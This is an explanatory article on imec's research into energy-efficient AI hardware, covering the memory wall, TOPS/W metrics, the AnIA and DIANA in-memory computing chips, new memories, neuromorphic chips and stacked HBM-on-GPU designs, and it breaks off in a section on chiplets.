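# Imec's research on AI hardware and its energy use

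## What imec is and where the energy of AI computing goes

Imec is an independent, non-profit research centre for chip technology in Leuven, Belgium, founded in 1984. It develops manufacturing methods, circuits and chip designs together with the companies that later turn them into products. The competing chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel work side by side in its cleanrooms. Imec produces prototypes and small series but does not mass-produce chips. Part of its research aims at hardware that can run artificial intelligence (AI) on less energy.

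Imec had a workforce of 6,577 in 2025, according to its *Annual and sustainability report 2025*. Of these, 3,603 were its own staff, and the other 2,974 included 814 PhD students, 927 flexible workers and 719 people on assignment from partner companies. Total operating income was €1,216.9 million, up 17.7% from 2024. Turnover without public funding made up €846.3 million of that, or 69.5%. Public funding added €317.0 million: €145.3 million from the Flemish government's grant, €159.8 million in project subsidies and €11.9 million for imec's branches abroad. Most of the rest was a tax exemption on the wages of scientific staff.

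Joint research brings in most of imec's revenue. In its "industrial affiliation programmes", several companies share the costs, risks and results of early-stage research. Imec also sells prototyping and design services and invests in start-ups. It works at the early and middle stages of a technology, so a company must still turn a good result into a product before any user saves electricity. Imec attracts partners by showing that a technology is promising, so it is an interested party when it describes its own results, including those about energy.

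Patrick Vandenameele succeeded Luc Van den hove as imec's chief executive on 1 April 2026. Van den hove, who joined imec in 1984 and became chief executive in 2009, now chairs the board. Vandenameele started at imec in 1996, left in 2000 to found several technology companies, held senior posts at the chip companies Qorvo and HiSilicon, and returned in 2017. Imec wrote in January 2026 that he oversaw its research strategy before his appointment.

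### Multiplying weights by inputs

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, and adds up the products. The sums become the input of the next layer. Training sets the weights, and inference runs the trained network on new data without changing them.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 4 and 2, and a grid of four weights, with 2 and −1 in the top row and 3 and 0.5 in the bottom row. Each row gives one output:

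- top row: (2 × 4) + (−1 × 2) = 6
- bottom row: (3 × 4) + (0.5 × 2) = 13

This is a matrix-vector multiplication, which multiplies a grid of numbers (the matrix) by a list of numbers (the vector). Engineers call one multiplication and its addition a multiply-accumulate and usually count it as two operations, so this layer takes four multiply-accumulates, or eight operations. The network then applies a simple function to each output, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In a realistic layer, this function adds little to the total computation. A grid of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs about 16.8 million multiplications, while the function runs only 4,096 times.

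Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do the same arithmetic in two phases. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes how the model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, so the processor can use each weight it loads for many words. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a single user, generation is a series of matrix-vector multiplications. The processor uses each weight it loads for one multiply-accumulate before replacing it with the next, and must load all the weights again for the next token. At every step, it must also reread the key-value cache, a record of the earlier text that grows with every token.

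### The memory wall and the energy of moving data

Most computers keep data in one place and calculate in another. The processor can calculate only as fast as the memory delivers numbers, and memory has improved more slowly than processors. Imec defined this "memory wall" in 2023 as memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, failing to keep up with processor performance. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the computing speed of Nvidia's graphics processors on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

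A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 processor reads 8 terabytes a second from its memory and must read every weight to generate a token, so it can give a single user at most 57 tokens a second. At that rate it performs about 8 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of the 2,250 trillion that Patel and Singh list as its peak. Operators use more of this capacity by serving many users at once, because each weight read from memory is then used for all of them. Each user still needs a separate key-value cache, so serving more users at once doesn't reduce that part of the memory traffic.

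The memory wall concerns speed, but the physical separation of memory and processor that causes it also increases energy use. A signal uses energy to charge the wire it travels along, and the path from a separate memory chip is far longer than the wires inside a multiplier. Patel and Singh put the energy for fetching one 64-bit number from DRAM, a computer's main memory, at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the processor. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) gives a smaller ratio for DRAM, about 200 times the energy of a multiply-accumulate, and about 10 times for SRAM, the faster memory on the processor chip.

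Patel and Singh's figures come from Mark Horowitz's estimates for 45-nanometre chips, a generation that dates from the late 2000s, so they need checking against current memory. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison of memory types, an ordinary DDR5 module draws 12 watts to deliver 51 gigabytes a second, or about 235 picojoules per byte. That is nearly 1,900 picojoules for a 64-bit number, well within Patel and Singh's range. But the processors that run large AI models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. A stack of the latest generation, HBM4, draws 40 watts to deliver 1,638 gigabytes a second, or about 24 picojoules per byte. The old figure is therefore about ten times too high for these processors, though fetching a weight still takes more energy than using it once.

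### Operations per joule

Chip designers usually state energy efficiency in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. *When In-memory Computing Meets Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as the number of operations, in trillions, divided by running time multiplied by power. Time multiplied by power is energy, so TOPS/W is simply trillions of operations per joule. The energy of one operation is the inverse:

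energy per operation in picojoules = 1 ÷ (TOPS/W)

A chip with an efficiency of 1 TOPS/W uses 1 picojoule per operation, and one with 1,000 TOPS/W uses a thousandth of that, or 1 femtojoule. Commercial AI chips for edge use, which run close to the source of the data rather than in a distant data centre, reach about 1 to 100 TOPS/W, according to imec's *Machine learning accelerators*. This corresponds to between 1 picojoule and 10 femtojoules per operation. Imec's goal for inference is 10,000 TOPS/W, or 0.1 femtojoule per operation.

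TOPS/W figures are comparable only at the same numeric precision. Long multiplication of two 8-bit numbers produces 64 one-bit products to add up, while two 4-bit numbers produce 16, yet each counts as one multiplication. A designer can therefore raise a chip's TOPS/W by using shorter numbers. Google's Ironwood processor has a listed peak of 2,307 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 4,614 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Patel and Singh put its power at roughly 600 watts, which gives 3.8 TOPS/W with 16-bit numbers and 7.7 with 8-bit numbers.

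Using shorter numbers is a saving only if the network still gives good answers, which it often does. Several methods compress the weights of language models to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The inputs to each layer are harder to shorten because, in larger models, a few of them are around a hundred times bigger than the rest, and coarse rounding then ruins the result. A TOPS/W figure therefore means little unless the precision and accuracy are reported with it.

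The other thing to ask is how much of the chip the figure covers. Peak efficiency is the TOPS/W of one computing block at its best setting, without the rest of the chip. System-level efficiency covers a whole chip that runs a complete neural network, with memory traffic and control circuits included. A formula in *Pagoda* (2025), a study of edge processors, connects the two. Leaving aside the power that a chip draws when idle, it comes down to:

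energy per operation = energy of the arithmetic + (energy per byte moved ÷ operations per byte)

If the chip moves hardly any data per operation, the last term is close to zero and efficiency is close to its peak. When moving data takes as much energy as arithmetic, efficiency falls to half the peak.

With HBM4, system-level efficiency can fall much further below the peak. A chip whose arithmetic runs at 1 TOPS/W uses 1 picojoule per operation. If it fetches 8-bit weights and uses each one once, each byte supports two operations, so the 24 picojoules needed to fetch it add 12 picojoules to each operation. The total is 13 picojoules per operation, which gives a system-level efficiency of 0.077 TOPS/W, a thirteenth of the peak. Raising the arithmetic's efficiency to 1,000 TOPS/W would only reduce the total to just over 12 picojoules, saving less than 8% of the energy.

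If each weight instead serves 100 users before the chip discards it, data movement adds only 0.12 picojoule per operation, and the same improvement in arithmetic cuts the total energy about ninefold. An efficient computing block therefore saves a larger share of the total when the system around it fetches data less often.

Patel and Singh warn against judging language-model chips by peak TOPS/W, because the arithmetic units are idle most of the time and data movement takes most of the energy. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already asked designers to report energy for named networks, the numeric precision used, and the amount of data read from and written to off-chip memory.

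### Imec's approaches

Imec works on the problem from several sides:

- Computing in memory leaves the weights where they are and multiplies inside the memory array, which, by imec's account, saves most of the power that moving data would take.
- Neuromorphic chips borrow from the brain, and most of them compute only when a signal, called a spike or event, arrives.
- Stacking and chiplets (small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package) shorten the path between memory and processor, and in November 2026 imec presented a reference process for silicon interposers, the bases that connect chiplets, as Bezemer (2026), in *Imec komt met referentieproces voor silicium-interposers*, reported.
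- Superconducting logic uses circuits so cold that they lose their electrical resistance, and on 1 December 2026 the company Great Sky announced that it would develop AI chips of this type with imec, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*.
- Joint design of hardware and software fits chips and AI models to each other from the start, with tools such as imec.kelis, which models the performance of data centres for language models before anyone builds them.

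Computing in memory saves the energy of fetching weights only if the weights fit in that memory. Ma and Patterson recall that Cerebras and Groq filled very large chips with SRAM to avoid external memory, but language models soon outgrew it, and both companies later had to add DRAM. Small networks in sensors and other edge devices fit more easily, and imec says its in-memory chips are meant for these.

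Engineers disagree about how close memory and logic should be in data centres. Patel and Singh consider computing in or near memory, alongside existing processors, the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall. Ma and Patterson prefer to keep logic on a separate chip, either next to the memory or stacked with it. If processors were inside the memory chip, programmers would have to split a language model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes, and the processors would have to stay within a tight heat limit. Ma and Patterson consider these drawbacks less serious on phones, which run smaller models for a single user.

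The case for joint design is that a new chip takes years to design, test and produce, while AI models change much faster. Imec therefore considers it unsustainable to build a new chip for every new type of AI. Part of its response is imec.AI-labs, a team of a few dozen experts that studies future kinds of AI to tell chip designers what to prepare for. Imec's *AI research* lists three directions for the team: specialised AI agents that coordinate in ordinary language, models that predict the consequences of an action before taking it, and systems that absorb new knowledge without losing the old. The link between this work and energy use is indirect. Van den hove expects the next generations of AI to learn continually from experience, whereas today's language models learn in a separate training phase. If he is wrong, chips designed for continual learning will be less useful.

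### Three kinds of evidence

Imec and its partners have measured some of these approaches on test chips. A measurement shows that a circuit works and how much energy the measured part used, at a stated precision and on a stated task. Only a test that includes the memory, the control circuits and a whole network can show how much energy a complete product would use.

Models and simulations cover systems that nobody has built yet, such as a data centre with superconducting processors. They are good for comparing designs and finding which component limits the rest. Their results depend on the engineers' assumptions, especially about parts that exist only as plans.

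The evidence from outside the laboratory consists of products on sale, the electricity that data centres use, and earlier forecasts compared with what happened. Only this evidence can show whether a saving has reached users and whether imec's warnings about AI's energy demand fit the facts. Causes are hard to isolate, because chips, software and the number of users all change at once.

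## Measurements on test chips: analog in-memory computing and neuromorphic processors

Imec's best-known efficiency figure is up to 2,900 TOPS/W, for a test chip called the Analog Inference Accelerator (AnIA). Imec and GlobalFoundries (2020) announced the chip and this figure on 8 July 2020. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, supplied the 22-nanometre manufacturing process. AnIA uses analog in-memory computing, which means it adds up electrical signals inside the memory array and converts only the sum to a digital number.

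### How AnIA multiplies

The chip measures 4 square millimetres and takes 1,024 inputs to 512 outputs. Diederik Verkest, who ran imec's machine-learning programme, explained its operation in eeNews Europe's *‘In Memory’ slashes edge AI power consumption*:

1. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1. An SRAM cell holds only two values, so AnIA stores each weight in two cells and adds a few transistors that do the multiplication.
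2. A converter turns each digital input into an electrical pulse. The larger the input, the longer the pulse.
3. Each cell produces a signal proportional to its weight times its input, and the signals from all the cells in a column add up on a shared line.
4. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of the line turns the sum into a digital number.

For example, with inputs of 4, 2 and 3 and weights of 1, −1 and 0, the line collects 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. AnIA does this for 1,024 inputs on 512 lines at once. One pass performs 524,288 multiply-accumulates but needs only 512 conversions at the outputs. Converters use a lot of energy, so the saving depends on sharing each conversion among many products.

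### Two efficiency figures for one chip

According to MfgRobots' *Imec & GlobalFoundries Reveal 2900 TOPS/W Processor‑in‑Memory Chip for Ultra‑Efficient AI*, AnIA reached 1,800 to 2,900 TOPS/W at a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and 1,050 to 1,500 TOPS/W at 0.8 volts. The lower voltage saves energy but slows the chip from 23.5 to 5.8 trillion operations a second. At its most efficient, AnIA used 0.34 femtojoules per operation.

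A conference paper by Papistas, Cosemans and colleagues (2021) gives a lower figure, 1,540 TOPS/W, in its title. It probably describes the same chip, AnIA, at 0.8 volts. Papistas and Verkest, who co-wrote the paper, had presented AnIA to the press in 2020. The manufacturing generation also matches, and 1,540 is close to the top of AnIA's 0.8-volt range. Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst (2023), in *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures*, credit the 2021 design with about 1,800 TOPS/W, which matches the bottom of AnIA's 0.6-volt range. They found no higher peak among the analog designs they compared, and attribute the design's efficiency to efficient converters and a large array that spreads the converters' energy use over more operations.

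Whichever figure one takes, it is a peak efficiency: imec itself specifies that the 2,900 TOPS/W applies to vector-matrix multiplication.

AnIA scored one percentage point below a digital version with similar rounding on CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a network sorts small photographs into ten classes. The analog circuit therefore added little error of its own, but the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy the network had already lost when its weights were reduced to three values.

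Verkest also said that AnIA was ten to a hundred times more efficient than digital accelerators. That holds against commercial edge chips, which reach 1 to 100 TOPS/W, but many of those chips calculate with 8-bit weights. *PetaOps/W edge-AI µProcessors* (Gomony, de Putter and colleagues, 2023) reports that CUTIE, a digital design also made in 22 nanometres, reaches 1,036 TOPS/W with three-valued weights. AnIA's best result is less than three times CUTIE's, and its lowest is about the same. CUTIE's calculations are simpler, because its inputs also have only three values, while AnIA's have seven bits. Even so, much of the tenfold to hundredfold advantage comes from using simpler numbers, which digital circuits can also use.

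### DIANA, from the computing block to the whole chip

DIANA, which KU Leuven and imec presented in 2022, shows what happens when an analog array has to work as part of a complete processor. It combines three components:

- an analog core with 1,152 rows and 512 columns, which uses three-valued weights
- a digital core with a 16-by-16 grid of 8-bit multipliers
- a small general-purpose processor of the RISC-V type, which controls both cores and runs whatever they can't.

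MICAS (2022), the KU Leuven group that designed the chip, assigns layers to the digital core if they need high precision or would fill only a small part of the analog array, and assigns the rest to the analog core.

*DIANA* (2023) reports a peak of 600 TOPS/W for the analog core, with 7-bit inputs, three-valued weights (listed as 1.5 bits) and 6-bit outputs. The digital core peaks at 14 TOPS/W with 8-bit numbers throughout. Running complete networks, the chip reached 7.02 TOPS/W on CIFAR-10 and 5.56 on ImageNet, a harder test with larger photographs. In energy per operation:

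| Measurement on DIANA | TOPS/W | Femtojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Analog core, peak | 600 | 1.7 |
| Digital core, peak | 14 | 71 |
| Whole chip, CIFAR-10 | 7.02 | 142 |
| Whole chip, ImageNet | 5.56 | 180 |

It would be natural to blame the digital core for the low result. Suppose it performs 10% of the operations and the analog core 90%, both at their peaks. The average is then

(0.9 × 1.7) + (0.1 × 71) ≈ 8.6 femtojoules per operation,

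or about 116 TOPS/W, more than 16 times the CIFAR-10 result. Even if the digital core did all the work at its peak, the chip would use 71 femtojoules per operation, half of what it actually used. At least half of the energy must therefore have another explanation. Designers tend to measure peaks at the most favourable voltage and clock speed, so different settings may account for part of it. The rest comes from memory traffic, control circuits, and cores that are idle or poorly filled.

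#### Memory and control

A chip from UCLouvain, another Belgian university, gives an idea of how much power memory and control can take. It has no connection with imec, but its analog array has the same dimensions as DIANA's and also uses 22-nanometre technology. Kneip, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), who designed the chip, report that control circuits took 44% of the accelerator's power and local memory 36%. The array and its converters took only 19%. Counting those other circuits cut the peak efficiency sixfold, from 16,800 to 2,800 TOPS/W. (Both figures count operations on one-bit numbers, so they are not comparable with DIANA's.)

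DIANA also has to load new weights. Its analog array holds 589,824 weights, while ResNet-18, the network in the ImageNet test, has about 11.7 million. An array of this size would have to be refilled about 20 times to process one image, so most of the weights still have to be moved.

#### Layers that don't fill the array

Image networks such as ResNet consist mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over a picture. The number of input channels (versions of the picture that a layer receives) and the filter size determine how many rows of the memory array a layer occupies, and the number of filters determines how many columns.

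ResNet-20, the network in the CIFAR-10 test, has early layers with 16 input channels and 16 filters of 3 by 3 points. Each of these layers needs 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 rows and 16 columns, or 0.4% of DIANA's array. Each conversion then covers 144 products instead of 1,152, so the converters use eight times as much energy per product. DIANA can reduce the waste by storing copies of the weights and computing several points of the picture at once.

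Depthwise layers fit even worse, because each filter uses only one channel, so the columns have no inputs to share. Houshmand and colleagues found that networks with many such layers suit several small arrays better than one large array, although the chip then has to fetch and store intermediate results more often. Large arrays also lose their advantage in fully connected layers, where the chip uses each weight once per input and then has to replace it.

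#### Waiting for the other core

*Siracusa* (2023), a paper on another edge chip, lists DIANA's peak speeds as 29.5 trillion operations a second for the analog core and 0.14 trillion for the digital core. If the analog core again handled 90% of the operations and the digital core 10%, then for every trillion operations the analog core would need 0.03 seconds and the digital core 0.71 seconds. Even with both running in parallel, the analog core would be idle more than 95% of the time, and it would still leak current while idle.

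Measured running times confirm that peak speed is a poor guide to actual speed on DIANA. *HTVM* (Van Delm, Vandersteegen and colleagues, 2024) presents software that divides a network between DIANA's cores, and reports running times for four small benchmark networks on the chip. The RISC-V processor ran any layers that the chosen core didn't support.

| Network's task | Digital core | Analog core | Both cores |
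|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken keywords | 1.75 ms | 13.51 ms | 1.69 ms |
| Detecting people in images | 5.68 ms | 40.67 ms | 5.82 ms |
| Classifying images | 1.19 ms | 1.53 ms | 1.12 ms |
| Detecting abnormal machine sounds | 0.36 ms | 0.80 ms | 0.52 ms |

The analog core was slower than the digital core on every network, although its peak speed is about 200 times higher. Van Delm and colleagues blame the small number of channels, the time it takes to load weights for each layer, and the depthwise layers that had to run on the slow RISC-V processor. Using both cores cut the time by 3% and 6% on two networks and increased it on the other two. GAP9, a commercial edge chip, ran all four networks faster than DIANA at the same clock speed. The tests measured time, so they don't show which core used less electricity. The team includes Marian Verhelst, who heads the group that designed DIANA,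 so it had no reason to make the chip look bad.

Better scheduling recovers part of the loss. DIANA can take a small piece of the picture through several layers, rather than finishing each layer before starting the next, so that both cores have work at the same time. For one ResNet, IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2022) reports that this cut running time by 40% and the memory for intermediate results from 934 to 134 kilobytes. The intermediate results then fit in the 256-kilobyte memory that the cores share, whereas before they exceeded the combined capacity of that memory and the chip's 512-kilobyte main memory.

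Seven TOPS/W is a respectable result for a complete chip, but it is within the range of ordinary commercial edge chips. The analog core's 600 TOPS/W is a poor guide to how much electricity a user would save.

### Magnetic and ferroelectric memories

AnIA and DIANA store their weights in SRAM, which takes up a lot of space and loses its contents without power. To get closer to its target of 10,000 TOPS/W, imec is studying memories that keep their contents when switched off.

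SOT-MRAM, or spin-orbit-torque magnetic memory, stores one bit in the resistance of each cell. A cell has two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator, and its resistance is lower when the layers are magnetised in the same direction than in opposite directions. To write a bit, the chip sends current through a metal strip under the cell, which reverses the magnetisation of one layer. To read it, the chip sends a much smaller current through the cell itself. Because the two currents take separate paths, designers can give the cell a high resistance without making it harder to write.

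In analog in-memory computing, the chip applies an input as a voltage. The current through each memory cell equals the voltage divided by the cell's resistance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on one wire. Large currents cause voltage drops along the wire, which distort the sum. Cells with high resistance keep the currents small, which also saves energy.

Imec has worked on using SOT-MRAM for analog in-memory computing since at least 2020, when Doevenspeck, Garello and colleagues published *SOT-MRAM based Analog in-Memory Computing for DNN inference*. In 2021, largely the same team proposed a cell with several magnetic pillars in *Multi-pillar SOT-MRAM for Accurate Analog in-Memory DNN Inference*. The extra pillars let a cell store more than two levels, and so a more precise weight.

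The most detailed recent measurements come from outside imec, from Politecnico di Milano, the chipmaker TSMC and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute. *High-Accuracy, High-Performance In-Memory Computing* (Carletti, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of cells from 64 chips on one wafer. Their resistance varied by about 5%, compared with about 15% for competing memories. The cells switched in 5 nanoseconds and survived at least 10 trillion write cycles. Carletti and colleagues consider imec's multi-pillar cell impractical for this purpose because it is larger, harder to make, more complicated to write and more sensitive to variation. They prefer two simple cells per weight, which give the values −1, 0 and 1, as in AnIA.

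Their networks, however, ran only in simulation, where image recognition lost no accuracy with the measured 5% variation. The design also replaces each analog-to-digital converter with a comparator, which detects only whether a sum is positive or negative. This would save energy, but it restricts the chip to networks that can work with one-bit signals between layers. Nobody has yet measured how much energy such a chip would use with its comparators, control circuits and memory for intermediate results. On DIANA, the circuits around the array affected energy use more than the array itself.

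Ferroelectric memory is at a similar stage. It stores a bit as the direction of electric polarisation in a material, which remains after the voltage is removed. Belga News Agency's *Imec reports advances in energy-efficient AI memory research* summarises two results that imec presented at a chip conference in Honolulu in June 2026. One is a capacitor that works at a lower voltage without losing performance or durability, and might eventually replace DRAM. The other is a five-layer stack of memory cells, the first of its type, with a better way of erasing data. A lower voltage reduces the energy of each write, and stacking fits more data into the same area. Neither result involves a neural network, and imec says the work is still research.

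### Computing only when something happens

Neuromorphic chips save energy in a different way. Most of them run spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief signals, called spikes, instead of numbers. Each neuron keeps a running total. When a spike arrives, the chip adds the weight of that connection to the total, and when the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets the total. Because a spike is either present or absent, the chip doesn't need to multiply, and it does no computation where no spike arrives.

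For a layer of 1,000 neurons, each connected to the same 1,000 inputs, an ordinary chip performs a million multiply-accumulates every time it processes the inputs, even if none of them have changed. If only 20 inputs send a spike, an event-driven chip performs 20,000 additions.

Whether this saves energy depends on how much each addition uses. For each one, the chip must fetch a weight and update the neuron's total in memory, and spikes arrive too irregularly for the chip to reuse each fetched weight in many calculations. Gomony and colleagues work in CONVOLVE, a European project on edge chips that includes KU Leuven. They found that spiking chips use picojoules per operation, while the best chips for ordinary networks come close to one femtojoule.

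The figures for Kraken, a research chip that contains both a spiking engine and the CUTIE design, allow an estimate of how rare spikes must be for the spiking engine to use less energy. The spiking engine uses about 0.9 picojoules to process one spike at one connection, and CUTIE uses about 1.9 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, so the spiking engine uses less energy only if spikes reach fewer than about 1 in 470 connections. Against DIANA's digital core, which uses 143 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, the limit is about 1 in 6. Spiking networks usually need several time steps to reach an answer, and with ten steps this second limit falls to about 1 in 60 per step. These estimates are rough because the engines use numbers of different bit widths and all the figures are for peak efficiency.

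Event-driven chips are therefore most promising for sensors that must run continuously but rarely detect anything, such as a microphone used to detect a keyword. In a constantly changing scene, most of the advantage disappears. Ordinary chips can also save energy in quiet periods. TinyVers, an edge chip for ordinary neural networks, draws only 1.7 microwatts in deep sleep, but it can't analyse anything in that state, so something else has to detect when to wake it.

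Imec develops its neuromorphic chips at Holst Centre in Eindhoven, which it runs with the Dutch research organisation TNO. One of them, µBrain, is a fully digital spiking chip designed to use extremely little power. Paul Detterer, an imec engineer at Holst Centre, said in IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026) that the early chips were very efficient but had few uses. Imec's in-memory computing hardware similarly worked well for the one application it was designed for but was hard to use for anything else. The team therefore moved to near-memory computing, which places processors next to the memory and gives up some efficiency for flexibility.

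Imec's newer designs combine specialised circuits with programmable ones. In IO+'s *‘Energy efficiency is the unifying challenge across AI’* (2025), Christian Bachmann, who manages imec's edge-computing research, described hybrids of ordinary and spiking networks, each doing the work that suits it. This fits Gomony and colleagues' advice to favour ordinary networks in the short term while research on spiking ones continues. In July 2026 Detterer's team was measuring a second-generation chip that had just come back from the factory. A useful test would run the same task on that chip and on a good conventional one, and compare the energy each uses per answer, including during quiet periods.

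## Models and simulations: the 10,000 TOPS/W target, stacked chips and superconducting logic

Imec's target of 10,000 TOPS/W goes back to a design study from December 2019, seven months before imec announced AnIA. In *Towards 10000TOPS/W DNN inference with analog in-memory computing*, Cosemans, Verhoef and colleagues (2019) presented a circuit blueprint for an analog array and the requirements for its memory cells. They expected such an array to be at least ten times as efficient as the best possible digital design.

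### What the blueprint requires of a memory cell

At 10,000 TOPS/W, a multiply-accumulate (two operations) can use only 0.2 femtojoules. A cell that passes 1 microampere at 1 volt uses that much in 0.2 nanoseconds, so the current has to be very small. *Memory Devices and A/D Interfaces* (Caselli, Debacker and Boni, 2022), a tutorial with a co-author from imec, takes two limits from the blueprint: a current below 1 microampere, or a resistance above 1 megaohm.

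The limits also protect accuracy. If 1,000 cells of 1 megaohm share a wire at 1 volt, the wire carries 1 milliampere. With cells of 0.1 megaohm it carries 10 milliamperes, and the voltage drop that distorts the sum is ten times larger. But cells with very high resistance take longer to produce a readable signal.

Caselli and colleagues compare ordinary SRAM with three newer memories, including resistive memory (RRAM) and IGZO memory. RRAM stores a bit by forming or breaking a conducting filament. IGZO memory is a type of DRAM whose transistors, made of indium-gallium-zinc oxide, leak so little that it holds a weight for tens of seconds.

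| Memory | Meets the current or resistance limit | Keeps data without power | Cell size | Variation between cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Yes | No | Very large | Low |
| RRAM | No | Yes | Medium | High |
| SOT-MRAM | Yes | Yes | Medium | Low |
| IGZO DRAM | Yes | No | Small | High |

SOT-MRAM looks best in this table, but its two states differ only slightly in resistance. The sums are therefore close together, which makes the analog-to-digital converter harder to design. In 2022, none of the three newer memories was available in the most advanced manufacturing processes.

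### The energy cost of the converters

Even a perfect memory cell would leave the converters. Houshmand and colleagues include them in their cost model, which estimates the energy of one conversion in femtojoules as

(100 × n + 0.001 × 4ⁿ) × V²

where n is the number of bits and V the supply voltage. The first term dominates up to about ten bits. Beyond that, each extra bit nearly quadruples the energy.

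The number of bits depends mainly on the weights. In an example by Caselli and colleagues, a column adds up 1,024 products of 8-bit inputs and 2-bit weights. The signal could in principle vary by 1 volt, but nearly all sums fall within 41 millivolts. To add no noticeable error, the converter must distinguish steps of about 0.7 millivolts, which takes five to six bits. Their formula gives much smaller steps for more precise weights. Combining it with the cost model, at 0.8 volts and with the same 41-millivolt range, gives the highest efficiency an array could reach if its converters were the only part that used energy:

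| Weight precision | Converter resolution | Energy per conversion | Highest possible efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 6 bits | 387 femtojoules | 5,300 TOPS/W |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 554 femtojoules | 3,700 TOPS/W |
| 8 bits | 12 bits | 11,500 femtojoules | 180 TOPS/W |

At 0.6 volts the limit for 2-bit weights rises to 9,400 TOPS/W, which is still short of the target even without counting the energy used by the memory cells. Reaching 10,000 would take better converters, an even lower voltage or longer columns. Longer columns are not an easy solution, since Caselli and colleagues consider about 1,000 cells per column a good balance. The calculated limit may also be too high, because in three of the published chips that Houshmand and colleagues checked, the converters used about four times as much energy as the model predicted. Many designers accept coarser conversion and lose some accuracy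 instead.

### Analog or digital

A year after the blueprint, several of the same imec engineers examined its weak points with KU Leuven in *Opportunities and Limitations of Emerging Analog in-Memory Compute DNN Architectures* (Houshmand, Cosemans and colleagues, 2020). According to the paper, analog computing is more efficient only if a very large array shares the converters' energy use and the network uses most of that array. In the 2-bit example at 0.8 volts, a layer that fills only 144 of the 1,024 rows lowers the limit from 5,300 to about 750 TOPS/W. KU Leuven's later cost model repeats both conditions.

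Digital in-memory computing multiplies with logic gates beside the memory cells and adds the products in a tree of digital adders. It has no converters, and its results are exact. According to the cost model, a product of an 8-bit input and a 4-bit weight takes about 40 one-bit additions, and one with an 8-bit weight takes about 72. Going from 4-bit to 8-bit weights therefore raises the energy of the additions 1.8-fold, while the energy of an equally precise analog conversion rises about 21-fold. Analog has the advantage at low precision but loses it at around 8 bits unless the network tolerates errors.

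The type of network matters as well. Houshmand and colleagues ran their model on four designs, all with 4-bit inputs and weights, and on four small networks:

- ResNet8, an image classifier with ordinary convolutional layers, suited large analog arrays best. It fills many rows and uses each weight for many points of the picture.
- DeepAutoEncoder, which detects abnormal sounds, also fills a large array. But its layers are all fully connected, so reloading the weights cancels the benefit.
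- MobileNetV1 and DS-CNN, which detect people and spoken keywords, ran more efficiently on many small arrays. Digital designs are easier to divide in this way because they have no converters to share.

The model came within about 15% of the published figures for most chips, which makes it a reasonable guide to existing designs, though the tests covered only the peak efficiency of single blocks and not complete chips.

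A general tenfold advantage for analog circuits also looks unlikely because digital circuits improve with each manufacturing generation, while the efficiency of analog ones barely changes. Among the digital designs in the comparison, one in 22-nanometre technology reaches 89 TOPS/W and one in 5-nanometre technology reaches 254. If 10,000 TOPS/W is ten times the digital limit, that limit is 1,000, but the digital design CUTIE already reaches 1,036 with three-valued numbers. More precise digital designs are far below that level, so analog could still lead by a wide margin for some networks.

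### Memory on top of the processor

For large language models, which don't fit in such arrays, imec is studying how to bring ordinary memory closer to the processor. Today's AI processors have their HBM stacks beside the graphics processor (GPU) on a silicon interposer, a 2.5D arrangement. Placing the stacks on top of the GPU would shorten the connections and allow more of them, but the GPU's heat would then have to escape through the memory.

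Imec simulated this arrangement with four HBM stacks of twelve memory dies each on one GPU, cooled from above. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025), the GPU peaked at 141.7 °C while training an AI model, compared with 69.1 °C for the 2.5D version with the same cooling. An imec press release (2025) gives the 3D peak as 140.7 °C.

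A combination of measures brought the peak down to 70.8 °C. *Breaking Thermal Bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU Integration via System-Technology Co-Optimization* (2025) lists four:

- removing the base die, the chip at the bottom of each HBM stack, which leaves one layer fewer for the heat to cross
- merging memory dies
- lowering the GPU's clock speed
- cooling the package from both sides.

James Myers, who directs imec's system technology programme, said that halving the clock speed lowered the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C, the target for the memory. The other measures must therefore account for the drop from 141.7 to 120 °C and most of the remaining drop to 70.8 °C.

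Halving the clock speed slowed training by 28%. If that means each training step took 28% longer, only about 28% of the original time depended on the clock. The GPU spent the rest waiting for memory or other processors, or doing work that doesn't speed up with the clock.

Myers also said that the stacked package still outperforms the 2.5D version, but he meant performance per unit of package area, not per joule. That is useful to an operator short of space. Shorter connections should reduce the energy needed to move each byte, though a memory chip also uses energy to read its own cells, wherever it sits. The simulation shows that engineers could cool such a stack, but not that the stack would save energy.

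### Chiplets, supercells and CMOS 2.0

Imec also wants to divide the processor itself into chiplets. Manufacturers can then make each part in the process that suits it, use the same part in several products, and throw away less silicon when a part is faulty. With one random defect per 10 square centimetres, for example, about 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips have no defects, compared with 82% of 2-square-centimetre chips.

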